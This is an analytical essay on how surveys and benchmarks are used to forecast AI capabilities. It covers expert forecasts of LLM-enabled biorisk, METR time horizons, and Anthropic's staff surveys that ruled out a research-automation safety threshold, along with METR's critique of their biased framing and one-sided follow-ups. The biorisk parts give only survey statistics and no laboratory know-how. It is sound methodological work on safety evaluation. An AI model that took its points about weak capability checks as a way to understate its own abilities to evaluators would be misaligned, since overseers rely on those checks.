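The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The institute recruited the experts from places including leading biology laboratories, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

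FRI asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked for the same probability under 13 hypothetical scenarios, each assuming that language models had reached a certain capability. The median expert gave 0.3% without any assumption. The median rose to 1.5% in a scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

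FRI also asked when AI would reach these capabilities. Most experts said between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected AI to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030.

According to the paper's abstract, the 1.5% figure prompted the researchers to find out how close AI was. They worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that had helped build the test, and found in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. FRI thought AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological risk.

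### A mistake about the present or about the pace

FRI's summary puts this result under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities", while TIME interpreted it as a lack of understanding of "the rate of AI progress". Misjudging current models and misjudging progress are different mistakes, and given the survey's dates, respondents could have made either. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after the responses had been collected, and FRI says in its summary that AI reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey. A respondent who said in January that AI could not yet match the top team may have been right about the models she could use, and her mistake would then be about how much AI would improve over the next three months.

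But many respondents were probably wrong about what AI could already do, too. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first models to outscore individual virologists on the test to February 2024, ten months before the survey began. Beating the best of five teams is harder, but anyone who knew how good the models were and answered "after 2030" must have thought that getting from one to the other would take more than five years. A simpler explanation seems to be that these respondents underestimated current AI. *Virologist Opinions*, a 2025 interview study, found that many virologists were sceptical of AI's current performance in their own research, and doubted even more that general-purpose models could help novices plan experiments. These doubts matched published evaluations of earlier models, so some of the virologists may have been right about those models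 but unaware of later progress.

Respondents could also have misjudged how well human virologists would score. The virologists who took the test averaged only 22.1%, on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that it outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in each virologist's field. Someone who assumed that good virologists would score 80% could have known exactly how well AI did and still have expected it to need years to catch up. When a survey defines a capability by comparison with people, the date a respondent gives depends on their beliefs about those people as well as about AI's current capability and progress. FRI could have avoided this by asking when AI would reach a fixed score, but then respondents would have had less idea of what the score meant.

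### When the condition is already true

For any one person, the two forecasts of risk have to fit together in a particular way:

overall risk = (chance that the condition holds × risk if it holds) + (chance that it does not × risk if it does not)

Suppose an expert called Elena gives exactly the median answers, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI matches the top team. She can then give AI at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5) of matching the team, and only if she thinks there would be no risk without that capability. If she puts the risk without it at 0.2%, the chance is only about 8%. Her two risk forecasts therefore imply that she doubts AI will be that good by early 2026, the date in FRI's scenarios, although neither is a forecast of AI capabilities.

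If Elena then learns that AI has already matched the top team, the chance becomes 100% and the second half of the sum disappears, so her overall risk should equal her risk under the condition. If she keeps to the 1.5%, then by her own reasoning her 0.3% was five times too low because she doubted that the condition was met. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from her mistaken view of existing AI, though it looks like the extra danger from a future advance.

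Both of the experts' figures are for 2028, and neither measures a rise over the past year. TIME's article, "Today’s AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", nevertheless says that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than they were a year earlier. Elena's estimate can rise fivefold even if AI hasn't improved since she made it. Similarly, a doctor who learns that her patient has smoked for decades will raise her estimate of his heart attack risk, although his risk is the same as it was the day before.

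FRI's result on safeguards also uses the 0.3% baseline. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. They put it at 0.4%, which FRI describes as close to the baseline, if AI companies and suppliers of genetic material also adopted certain precautions. But someone who accepts the test result and stands by the 1.5% estimate no longer believes that the baseline is 0.3%, and would have to reconsider what the precautions could achieve.

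To be consistent, Elena has to make her two numbers equal, but she could do this by lowering the 1.5% instead of raising the other number all the way to it. When she answered, she may have imagined a world in which AI had made astonishing progress by early 2026. Learning that an available chatbot had passed the test might persuade her that the test was easier, or less relevant to epidemics, than she had supposed.

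The condition is also slightly ambiguous. FRI's memo describes results "achieved in the first quarter of 2026", while its post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. AI that could match the top team in April 2025 would almost certainly do so again a year later, which would meet the second version. A strict reader of the first could object that AI had achieved the result too early.

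### What the medians cannot show

The sum holds for each consistent person but may not hold for a group's medians, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. The three invented experts below are all consistent.

| Expert | Chance that the condition holds | Risk if it holds | Risk if it does not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
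| Omar | 60% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Ines | 60% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 2.00% |
| Median | 60% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.30% |

The group has the same two medians as FRI's experts, 0.3% and 1.5%. A single person who gave both figures could put the probability of the condition at no more than 20%, yet two of these three people put it at 60%. The second median is five times the first, but Ruth expects the capability to multiply the overall risk by more than 12, while Omar and Ines expect it to multiply the risk by less than one and a half.

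So the gap between FRI's medians doesn't measure how much the experts doubted the condition. If all of them had been certain of it and consistent, each person's two numbers would have been equal, and so would the medians. The gap therefore shows that not all of them were certain and consistent, but little else. The separate question about dates is better evidence, because the median respondent thought AI was years away from matching the top team. FRI could learn more by calculating the gap for each respondent and checking whether it was larger among those who gave late dates.

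### A test score and help in a laboratory

One reply is that AI can answer questions about laboratory work very well without being much use to someone doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. They found no significant difference in how many completed the core laboratory tasks (6.6% without the models, 5.2% with them). In a later analysis of their pooled data, the estimated benefit on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers conclude that there is a gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness.

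The reply doesn't make the experts' dates correct, because FRI asked when AI would reach a certain result on a test, and AI had already reached it. The trial does cast doubt on the 1.5%, since the experts may have attached too much danger to a test score. That gives Elena good reason to lower the number, though perhaps not all the way to 0.3%, because the trial involved novices and mid-2025 models, while her forecast is about 2028 and includes people with training.

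Before the trial's results were known, FRI asked a second group to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the 77 respondents (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) greatly overestimated the novices. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

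The first group had underestimated how well current models did on the virology test, while the second overestimated how much they helped novices. Both errors concerned AI from roughly the same period, so it is hard to correct expert forecasts just by assuming that experts underrate AI. The virologists' estimate of 30% for novices without AI also makes it more plausible that some of the first group had overestimated people.

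The second group's median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition was slightly broader (100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) and SecureBio had published the virology result months earlier. If these respondents had known about the result and reacted as the first group's 1.5% implied, their median should have been much higher. They were different people, and some may never have heard of the test. Experts may also be poor at predicting how they will respond to news about AI. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a better check.

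### Whether to tell respondents first

Without the outside test, a government could reasonably have concluded from the first study that it had at least five years to prepare. Respondents put the risk at 0.3% and expected it to rise fivefold if AI became much better at virology, which they thought would probably not happen until the 2030s. Their answers alone would not have revealed the mistake, just as ESPAI's dates cannot show which respondents think a task is already feasible. The agreement between experts and superforecasters would even have made the dates look more trustworthy.

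FRI couldn't have told its respondents that AI matched the top team, because nobody had established this when they answered. If FRI had waited for the result, its question about risk if AI matched the top team would have been pointless, because everyone would have known that it did. The risk forecasts would have started from a more accurate view of AI, but FRI would not have discovered how far the experts' beliefs were from that view, which was one of the study's main findings.

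Parry and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how learning the trial's result affects forecasts. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, and either could have caused this. For comparison, FRI would have needed to ask some respondents again without showing them anything new.

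Knowing the result may also have drawn the experts' other answers towards it. They forecast what share of novices with language models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%, just above the 5.2% they had been told. That could reflect good judgement, since one year may change little, or anchoring. At least everyone started from the same figure, as they do when FRI gives a current value beside a forecast in later LEAP waves (1.5 hours for one software measure in April 2026).

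Which fact a survey gives respondents matters at least as much as whether it gives one. By early 2026, FRI could have begun a survey on biological risk by saying that AI outperformed 94% of virologists on a test, or that it had made no significant difference to novices in a laboratory. Both statements are true of the AI of 2025, and they would probably push the forecasts in opposite directions. Giving both would be fairer, though respondents would still have to decide which matters more for an epidemic. If FRI first asked respondents for their view of current AI, it would at least have a record of what they believed before either fact influenced them.

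## Forecasts that start from a stated baseline

Murphy defended the three-scenario question partly by arguing that LEAP's measurable questions leave less room for disagreement about current AI. This is partly right, because a measurable outcome prevents disputes in 2030 about what happened, but someone who doesn't know today's score on a test still has to guess it before forecasting a later one. FRI removes the need to guess in most of its measurable questions by giving a stated baseline, a measured present value that every respondent sees.

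On the invented scale, persons A and B both forecast 45, but A assumed that AI is now at 40 and B assumed that it is at 15. Suppose they read in the survey that AI is at 40, and each still expects the same gain as before. A still answers 45, but B now answers 70, so a reader can see that they disagree about progress.

### A time horizon of an hour and a half

In the LEAP wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI spends working. If a model has an 80% horizon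 of 1.5 hours, METR expects it to succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take an expert an hour and a half.

To estimate a horizon, METR times people on three collections of tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human's time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

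chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with H = 6 hours and k = 1. It has an even chance on a 6-hour task, a 20% chance on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a 1.5-hour task. So "6 hours" and "1.5 hours" both describe the same AI, and a survey that asked only how long a task AI could handle might get either answer. FRI's question fixed the reliability at 80% and gave the record at the time, 1.5 hours.

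Because everyone saw the same starting value, a reader can divide each forecast by it and get the progress that the group expected.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Rise from 1.5 hours | Year when AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 127% | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 133% | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 100% | 2037 |

Readers can also compare these forecasts with past trends. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes METR's original estimate that time horizons double about every seven months, and a faster estimate of about every 3.5 months for recent models. If the 80% horizon had grown from 1.5 hours at the slower rate, it would have reached about 3.4 hours by the end of December, matching the median expert's forecast. At the faster rate, it would have reached about 7.9 hours.

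The experts expected progress to fall behind even the slower trend. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 8 hours in September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would take one doubling every 29 to 39 months. The two medians may come from different experts, so no single expert need have expected such a sharp slowdown. The result is still far more informative than the share of a panel that chooses "moderate", and it depends on everyone having the same starting value.

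### When the baseline changes

The 1.5-hour baseline was out of date after 18 days. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours by the end of the year, and it had already risen by 1.6 hours. It had also passed the public's median forecast.

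An expert who answered 3.4 hours on 21 April expected the record to more than double. One who gave the same answer on 9 May, after seeing METR's update, expected it to rise by only 10%. A median that includes both has the same defect as a mixed question, because identical answers can start from different baselines. FRI could check how much this matters by comparing answers given before and after 8 May.

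The baseline was in one respect out of date when the survey opened. METR had evaluated an early version of Mythos in March, so 1.5 hours was the best published measurement but not the best that any existing AI could do. Panellists who knew more about unreleased models would have started from a higher number. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, which gives FRI some protection against this. But even forecasters without inside information could suspect that AI companies have better models than the latest one on a public chart.

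METR can also revise its numbers. A correction in March 2026 cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. FRI's baseline came after that correction, but another of the same size would lower the Mythos result to about two and a half hours. The public's forecast of 3 hours would then be above the record again, without any change in AI itself.

An earlier LEAP question shows how revising a baseline can change the interpretation of a forecast. FRI told panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A newer version of the underlying study then implied a baseline of 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues' abstract describes 18% as roughly four times the current level, which is true of the new baseline, but the experts had seen the old one and forecast a ninefold rise. The same paper's summary describes the median expert's more cautious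 estimate of 9% as "more than a four-fold increase", which is measured from the old 2%; from 4.1%, it would be little more than double.

Nobody knows what the experts would have answered if they had seen 4.1%. An expert who multiplies the baseline might have said 37%, one who adds percentage points to it might have said 20%, and one who had decided, regardless of the baseline, that AI would assist with 18% of work hours would still have said 18%. A stated baseline gives respondents a common starting point, but it doesn't show how they use it.

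FRI prepared for revisions more carefully in its question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. If Epoch AI changed the problems, FRI would try to have new models tested on the original set. FRI also checked whether respondents had noticed the 19% baseline. The best score to date can't fall, so any forecast below 19% had to be a mistake, and FRI raised it to 19%. Its checks together changed or removed fewer than 1% of forecasts. This is mildly encouraging, but the baseline check would miss a respondent who ignored the 19%, assumed that AI scored 5%, and forecast 30%.

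The last problem is that AIs can become too capable for a test to measure. METR put the 50% horizon of Mythos at "at least 16 hours" and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not regard them as robust. The 80% horizon is shorter, so the current tasks can measure it for more capable AIs, but perhaps not up to the 8 hours in FRI's question. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed at about 5, as for Mythos, an AI with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 41 hours. METR would probably need much longer tasks to measure such an AI well. Panellists' forecasts of the 80% horizon for 2030 therefore also depend on whether they expect METR to be able to measure it.

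### Wrong about the score or wrong about the speed

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the leading models solved none of its hard problems without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concluded that the median expert had substantially underestimated progress.

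A reader's comment under FRI's results gives the counts behind the percentages. The set had only 15 hard problems. When FRI asked the question, the best four models had each solved one (about 7%). GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median expert had in effect expected the record to rise from one problem to two in 2026 and five by 2030.

Anyone who knew about the 7% score could still have misjudged the ability behind it, because an AI that solves one problem out of 15 may or may not be close to solving several others. The same comment adds that the four models had not all solved the same problem, and that together they had solved three. By that count, existing AIs had already solved 20% of the set, and GPT-5.2 added two problems instead of four. With so few problems, luck also affects the score. An AI with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve at most one of the 15 about 17% of the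 time.

The timing also blurs the distinction between present and future capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, nine days before the survey closed, and the model must have existed in some form inside the company when the first panellists answered. Only the test result came after the survey, so part of what FRI counts as progress since then was a capability that already existed but that nobody had yet measured.

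These points excuse some of the error in the 2026 forecast but little of the error in the 2030 forecast. Even someone who started from 20% would reach 33% by expecting only two more problems to be solved in five years, which is very little progress from any starting point.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), had already found the same pattern in older forecasts. Both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Forecasters could look up AI's published scores on these benchmarks. If they did, they were wrong about the rate of improvement. This makes the benchmark results better evidence of a mistake about progress than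 the virology forecasts, where many respondents probably did not know how good AI already was.

Forecasters who know the current score do not always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, on which the best score began at 72%. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 81%, so forecasters expected a gain of 16 points and got 9. The 7-point error looks modest without the baseline, but it means they overestimated the gain by more than three-quarters. Some forecasters had argued that the score would rise quickly because AI companies work specifically to improve it. That is reasonable to consider, but companies' effort on one test is little indication of how much more capable AI will be in general.

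### Seven limitations with no figure for 2025

One LEAP question only partly separates the present from the future. FRI grouped the first wave's free-text lists of AI's cognitive limitations in 2025 and 2030 into seven limitations. In the second wave, FRI asked what percentage of the panel's experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that each was a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts. The median forecast was 20% for a lack of long-term memory, 30% for both shallow reasoning and poor collaboration between AI systems, and 35% for made-up or inaccurate information. It was higher for difficulty with unfamiliar tasks and for dealing with the physical world (both 50%), and for metacognition and continual learning (55%), which include noticing one's own errors and acquiring new skills after training.

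If 90% of the experts would have called memory a serious limitation in 2025, the 20% forecast for memory implies a dramatic improvement, but if only 25% would have, it implies hardly any change. We can't tell from the first wave how many would have. Its lists show that panellists had these seven limitations in mind, but someone who named three "main" limitations may have considered the other four serious too, so even a count of mentions would not be comparable with the forecasts.

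The explanations suggest that panellists judged current AI differently. Many of those who gave low numbers for inaccurate information thought AI already invented facts much less often than before. One panellist regarded Waymo's driverless taxis as robots on wheels, and took them as evidence that moving around the physical world was a manageable problem. A roboticist thought the task was much harder than many AI researchers believed.

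FRI plans to ask the panel in January 2031 whether each of the seven limitations remains serious "as of today", with "agree" and "disagree" as the options. It had already written this question by the 2025 survey, and asking it then would have supplied a baseline. Each panellist would have made seven more choices, and readers could have subtracted one percentage from the other. FRI would only have needed to drop the word "remain", which assumes that all seven limitations were serious to begin with.

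### Asking about speed directly

A survey can also ask about the pace of AI progress instead of the level of capability. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study, run with FRI, that asked whether AI progress would become at least three times faster. The respondents were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters.

METR and FRI measured progress by "effective compute", which combines larger amounts of computing with better algorithms. They defined its growth from an old model to a new one as how many times more computing than the old model used a team would have needed to match the new model with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the new model used twice as much computing, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute had grown fourfold. They asked whether, in some two-year period before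 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

"Three times faster" applies to the exponent here. If effective compute grew by a factor of F over the six years, the average yearly factor was F^(1/6). The same growth in two years requires a yearly factor of F^(1/2), the cube of the old one. For example, if effective compute grew a millionfold over the six years, it grew tenfold a year on average. The accelerated pace would be a thousandfold a year, whereas a respondent who tripled the yearly factor would be thinking of thirtyfold.

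The definition uses the recent pace of progress as the baseline, but nobody can measure that pace directly. Models from different years are so far apart that no single benchmark compares them fairly, so METR and FRI defined equal performance by what a hypothetical panel of experts would conclude about the models' economic value. In its introduction, METR also describes the acceleration as getting the past three years of improvements, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, every year. The formal question uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline instead. If progress was one and a half times as fast in the later period, tripling it would mean four and a half times the 2018 to 2024 pace.

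The median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The medians were closer, at 20.5% and 18%, when the two groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Assuming that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, changed the forecasts little because many respondents already expected this by 2027. METR warns that the sample was small and that some of the medians are fragile.

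METR saw signs in the written explanations that respondents understood the concepts differently, despite the detailed definition. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. This matters because the survey also asked how likely extreme events would be after such an acceleration, including a COVID-scale disaster and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters, with or without the acceleration.

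Different views of current AI could explain part of the split over AGI. On the invented scale, suppose AI's progress speeds up from 5 points a year to 15 for two years. Someone who puts current AI at 60 would then imagine AI at 90, while someone who puts it at 15 would imagine AI at 45. Because they picture very different machines, they would probably give different chances of a disaster, even if they accepted the same acceleration and agreed about what a machine of any given ability would do. The superforecasters also had other reasons for doubt, such as physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. Asking each respondent how far AI was from AGI in 2025 would help separate these explanations.

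## Anthropic's staff surveys on replacing a junior researcher

Anthropic also asks its own staff how far AI is from matching a person, and in February 2026 it based a safety decision mainly on their answers. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards when its models reach certain capabilities. One was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic worries that AI this capable could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk would no longer work.

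Anthropic used to check this threshold with automated research tasks, because a model that failed them could not do a researcher's job. By late 2025 its models were passing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have shown that it had not reached the threshold. Passing was only weak evidence that a model could do the job, because the tasks were short and well defined, unlike a researcher's work. Anthropic therefore surveyed staff who do that work.

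### Could it do the job now?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report accompanying the model, describes a survey of 18 technical staff. Most were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic also asked them directly, in a question the card paraphrases, whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. None thought it could, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats.

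Anthropic had decided beforehand that it could rule the threshold out if fewer than half of the respondents said yes and the median productivity boost was below 3×. The median was a 100% improvement, or 2×. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have ruled the threshold out even if eight of the 18 respondents had said that the model could already replace a junior colleague.

The question was about one model at one date, but it didn't specify the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, stores its notes and organises long jobs. Most respondents would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, which suggests that much of what they credited to the model depended on the software. Anthropic thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding were not very far from the threshold.

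### Three months of better tooling

Anthropic added scaffolding to the survey question for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the February 2026 system card, it asked 16 staff whether better scaffolding and tooling had a more than even chance of making the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

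To answer, a respondent has to judge the model's latent ability, meaning what it could do with better tools and instructions. The model already has this ability, but nobody can observe it until someone builds the tools. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run up to 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one, so changing the scaffold software raised the same model's result from the equivalent of just under a day of expert work to more than a working week.

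The respondent also has to forecast what Anthropic's engineers will get done in three months. Her answer combines the two judgments:

chance of a replacement in three months = chance that the model has the latent ability × chance that engineers bring it out in time, if it does

Suppose Hana is 90% sure the model has the ability but gives the engineers only a 40% chance of building the tools it needs by the deadline. Victor gives the model a 40% chance of having the ability and is 90% sure the engineers could get it working in time if it does. Both arrive at 36% and answer "unlikely", but their views differ in a way that matters for a safety decision. Hana thinks Anthropic is probably about to release a model that can do the job, and that the missing tools may be ready in the fourth month. Victor thinks the model probably can't do the job with any tools.

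This resembles the one-year allowance in ESPAI's definition of "feasible", except that here respondents were supposed to have a particular model in mind. Anthropic announced its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. An employee thinking three months ahead would naturally have pictured a newer model, and could have answered "likely" because she expected that model to do the job. The question was supposed to exclude such future improvement. So a favourable answer could mean that Opus 4.6 already did the work, that it would with effort, or that its successor would. Staff could report the first of these separately, which ESPAI's respondents could not do, but "likely" could mean either of the other two.

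### Asking five people what they had meant

Several of the five who answered "likely" or "already possible" had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. Some thought, for example, that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very small gains in their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result as 0 of 16.

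Survey organisers rarely go back to ask people what they meant. Anthropic did, and the answers suggest that the question had misled a good part of the sample. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the five had misread the question and how many had changed their minds, or what easier threshold those who misread it had in mind.

The count of zero was also slightly wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared unpublished material, reports that one of the five never directly answered the question as intended. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the result is then 15 people who thought the replacement unlikely and one whose view is unknown.

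A bigger weakness is that Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied high capability. Someone who said "unlikely" could have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, such as replacing every junior researcher in the company. Correcting mistakes in only one direction can only move the total towards "unlikely". METR rates this as a minor problem and saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Contacting even four or five of the other eleven would have shown whether the misreadings ran both ways.

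### From "unlikely" to "very low"

METR also quotes parts of the questionnaire that the system card leaves out. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the AI Safety Level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and Anthropic told staff in the first sentence that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this framing could have led employees to understate what the model could do. The table also described the improvements to scaffolding as "modest", a word that Anthropic's published accounts omit, so an employee who expected a replacement only after a major engineering effort could truthfully have answered "unlikely".

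The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considers this a significant problem because that answer covers any probability from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic would have published the same result of zero. Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, uses the survey to support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is "very low". METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents write any percentage, as well as using neutral wording and a larger sample.

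The small sample matters less. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had really said no, up to about 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Surveying 200 people would narrow that range, but Hana and Victor would still give the same answer.

METR also doubts that employees can judge these things well, particularly how much better scaffolding could improve a model they have hardly used. Its own trials had shown that developers misjudge how much AI affects their work. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about risk based on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, mainly its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

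Anthropic relied on its staff because a fixed set of tasks covering the whole job would be expensive to build and might still be less accurate than asking people who work with the model every day. For Opus 4.6, it recruited beyond the heaviest users because their work may be unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. It described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected to need expert judgment more often as models passed its tests.

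The decision also mattered less than it seems. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to apply a certain level of security, which it already did for Opus 4.6, and to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic prepared a report making that argument anyway, so that its compliance would not depend on such a difficult judgment. This seems a sensible response to an unreliable survey, and it probably improved safety more than a better questionnaire would have.

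### The same question without the follow-up

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, one thought it was already a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. The card doesn't include the wording of the question or the other 13 people's answers.

| Model | Respondents | Already a replacement | Possible within three months | After follow-up |
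|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 | No such question reported | No follow-up reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 3 ("likely") | Published as 0 of 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 (a 50% chance) | No follow-up |

Before any follow-up, 31% of respondents gave one of the two favourable answers about Opus 4.6, and 28% did so about Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. A survey that measured capability well should have shown a rise. But the surveys had few respondents and probably used different wording, so we can't tell from the two figures whether opinion changed.

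Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had last time, but didn't hold one. It was therefore using the misunderstandings in the first survey as a reason to discount the second. Since it knew that the question confused people, it could have added a sentence specifying the model, tools and job it meant. However, Anthropic no longer based its decision mainly on the survey, but on its experience of using Mythos Preview in daily work. The executive responsible for the scaling policy summed up that experience and judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones.

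### A doubling attributable to AI

METR's review contains another objection, which no rewording of the staff survey would meet. AI could make research much faster without replacing any researcher completely, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy covered this possibility. A model now crosses the threshold if it could substitute for the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. (The METR and FRI pilot also asked about a multiple of an earlier pace, but as a forecast.)

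Anthropic could measure the pace of improvement without guessing about hidden ability or next quarter's engineering. It combined the results of many benchmarks into one capability score per model and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period. Most of that range is more than twice as fast, so the decision depended on whether AI had caused the speed-up.

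Anthropic concluded that it had not, after interviewing the people behind the main advances, who said that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. This conclusion may well be right, but it again relies on employees' judgments of how much AI contributes to their work, and Anthropic could not publish the details. Anthropic also looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than first claimed. Here too it had followed up the positive claims, which it acknowledges introduces some selection bias.

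It also argued that the measurement "looks backward", because any speed-up before Mythos Preview came from earlier models and so could not show what Mythos Preview itself would do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this reverses the inference, because if weaker models had sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. Redwood is right about what to expect, but looking backward is still a limitation of the criterion, because if Anthropic waits for a sustained doubling in its results, it will learn what a model can do only after the model has done it.

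Anthropic's remaining argument came from a different staff survey, in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Redwood complains that outsiders can't tell what "productivity" meant. For example, an employee who spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and now writes it five times as fast, would finish the week's work in 24 hours. She could report an uplift of 5 for the coding alone or 1.7 for the whole week.

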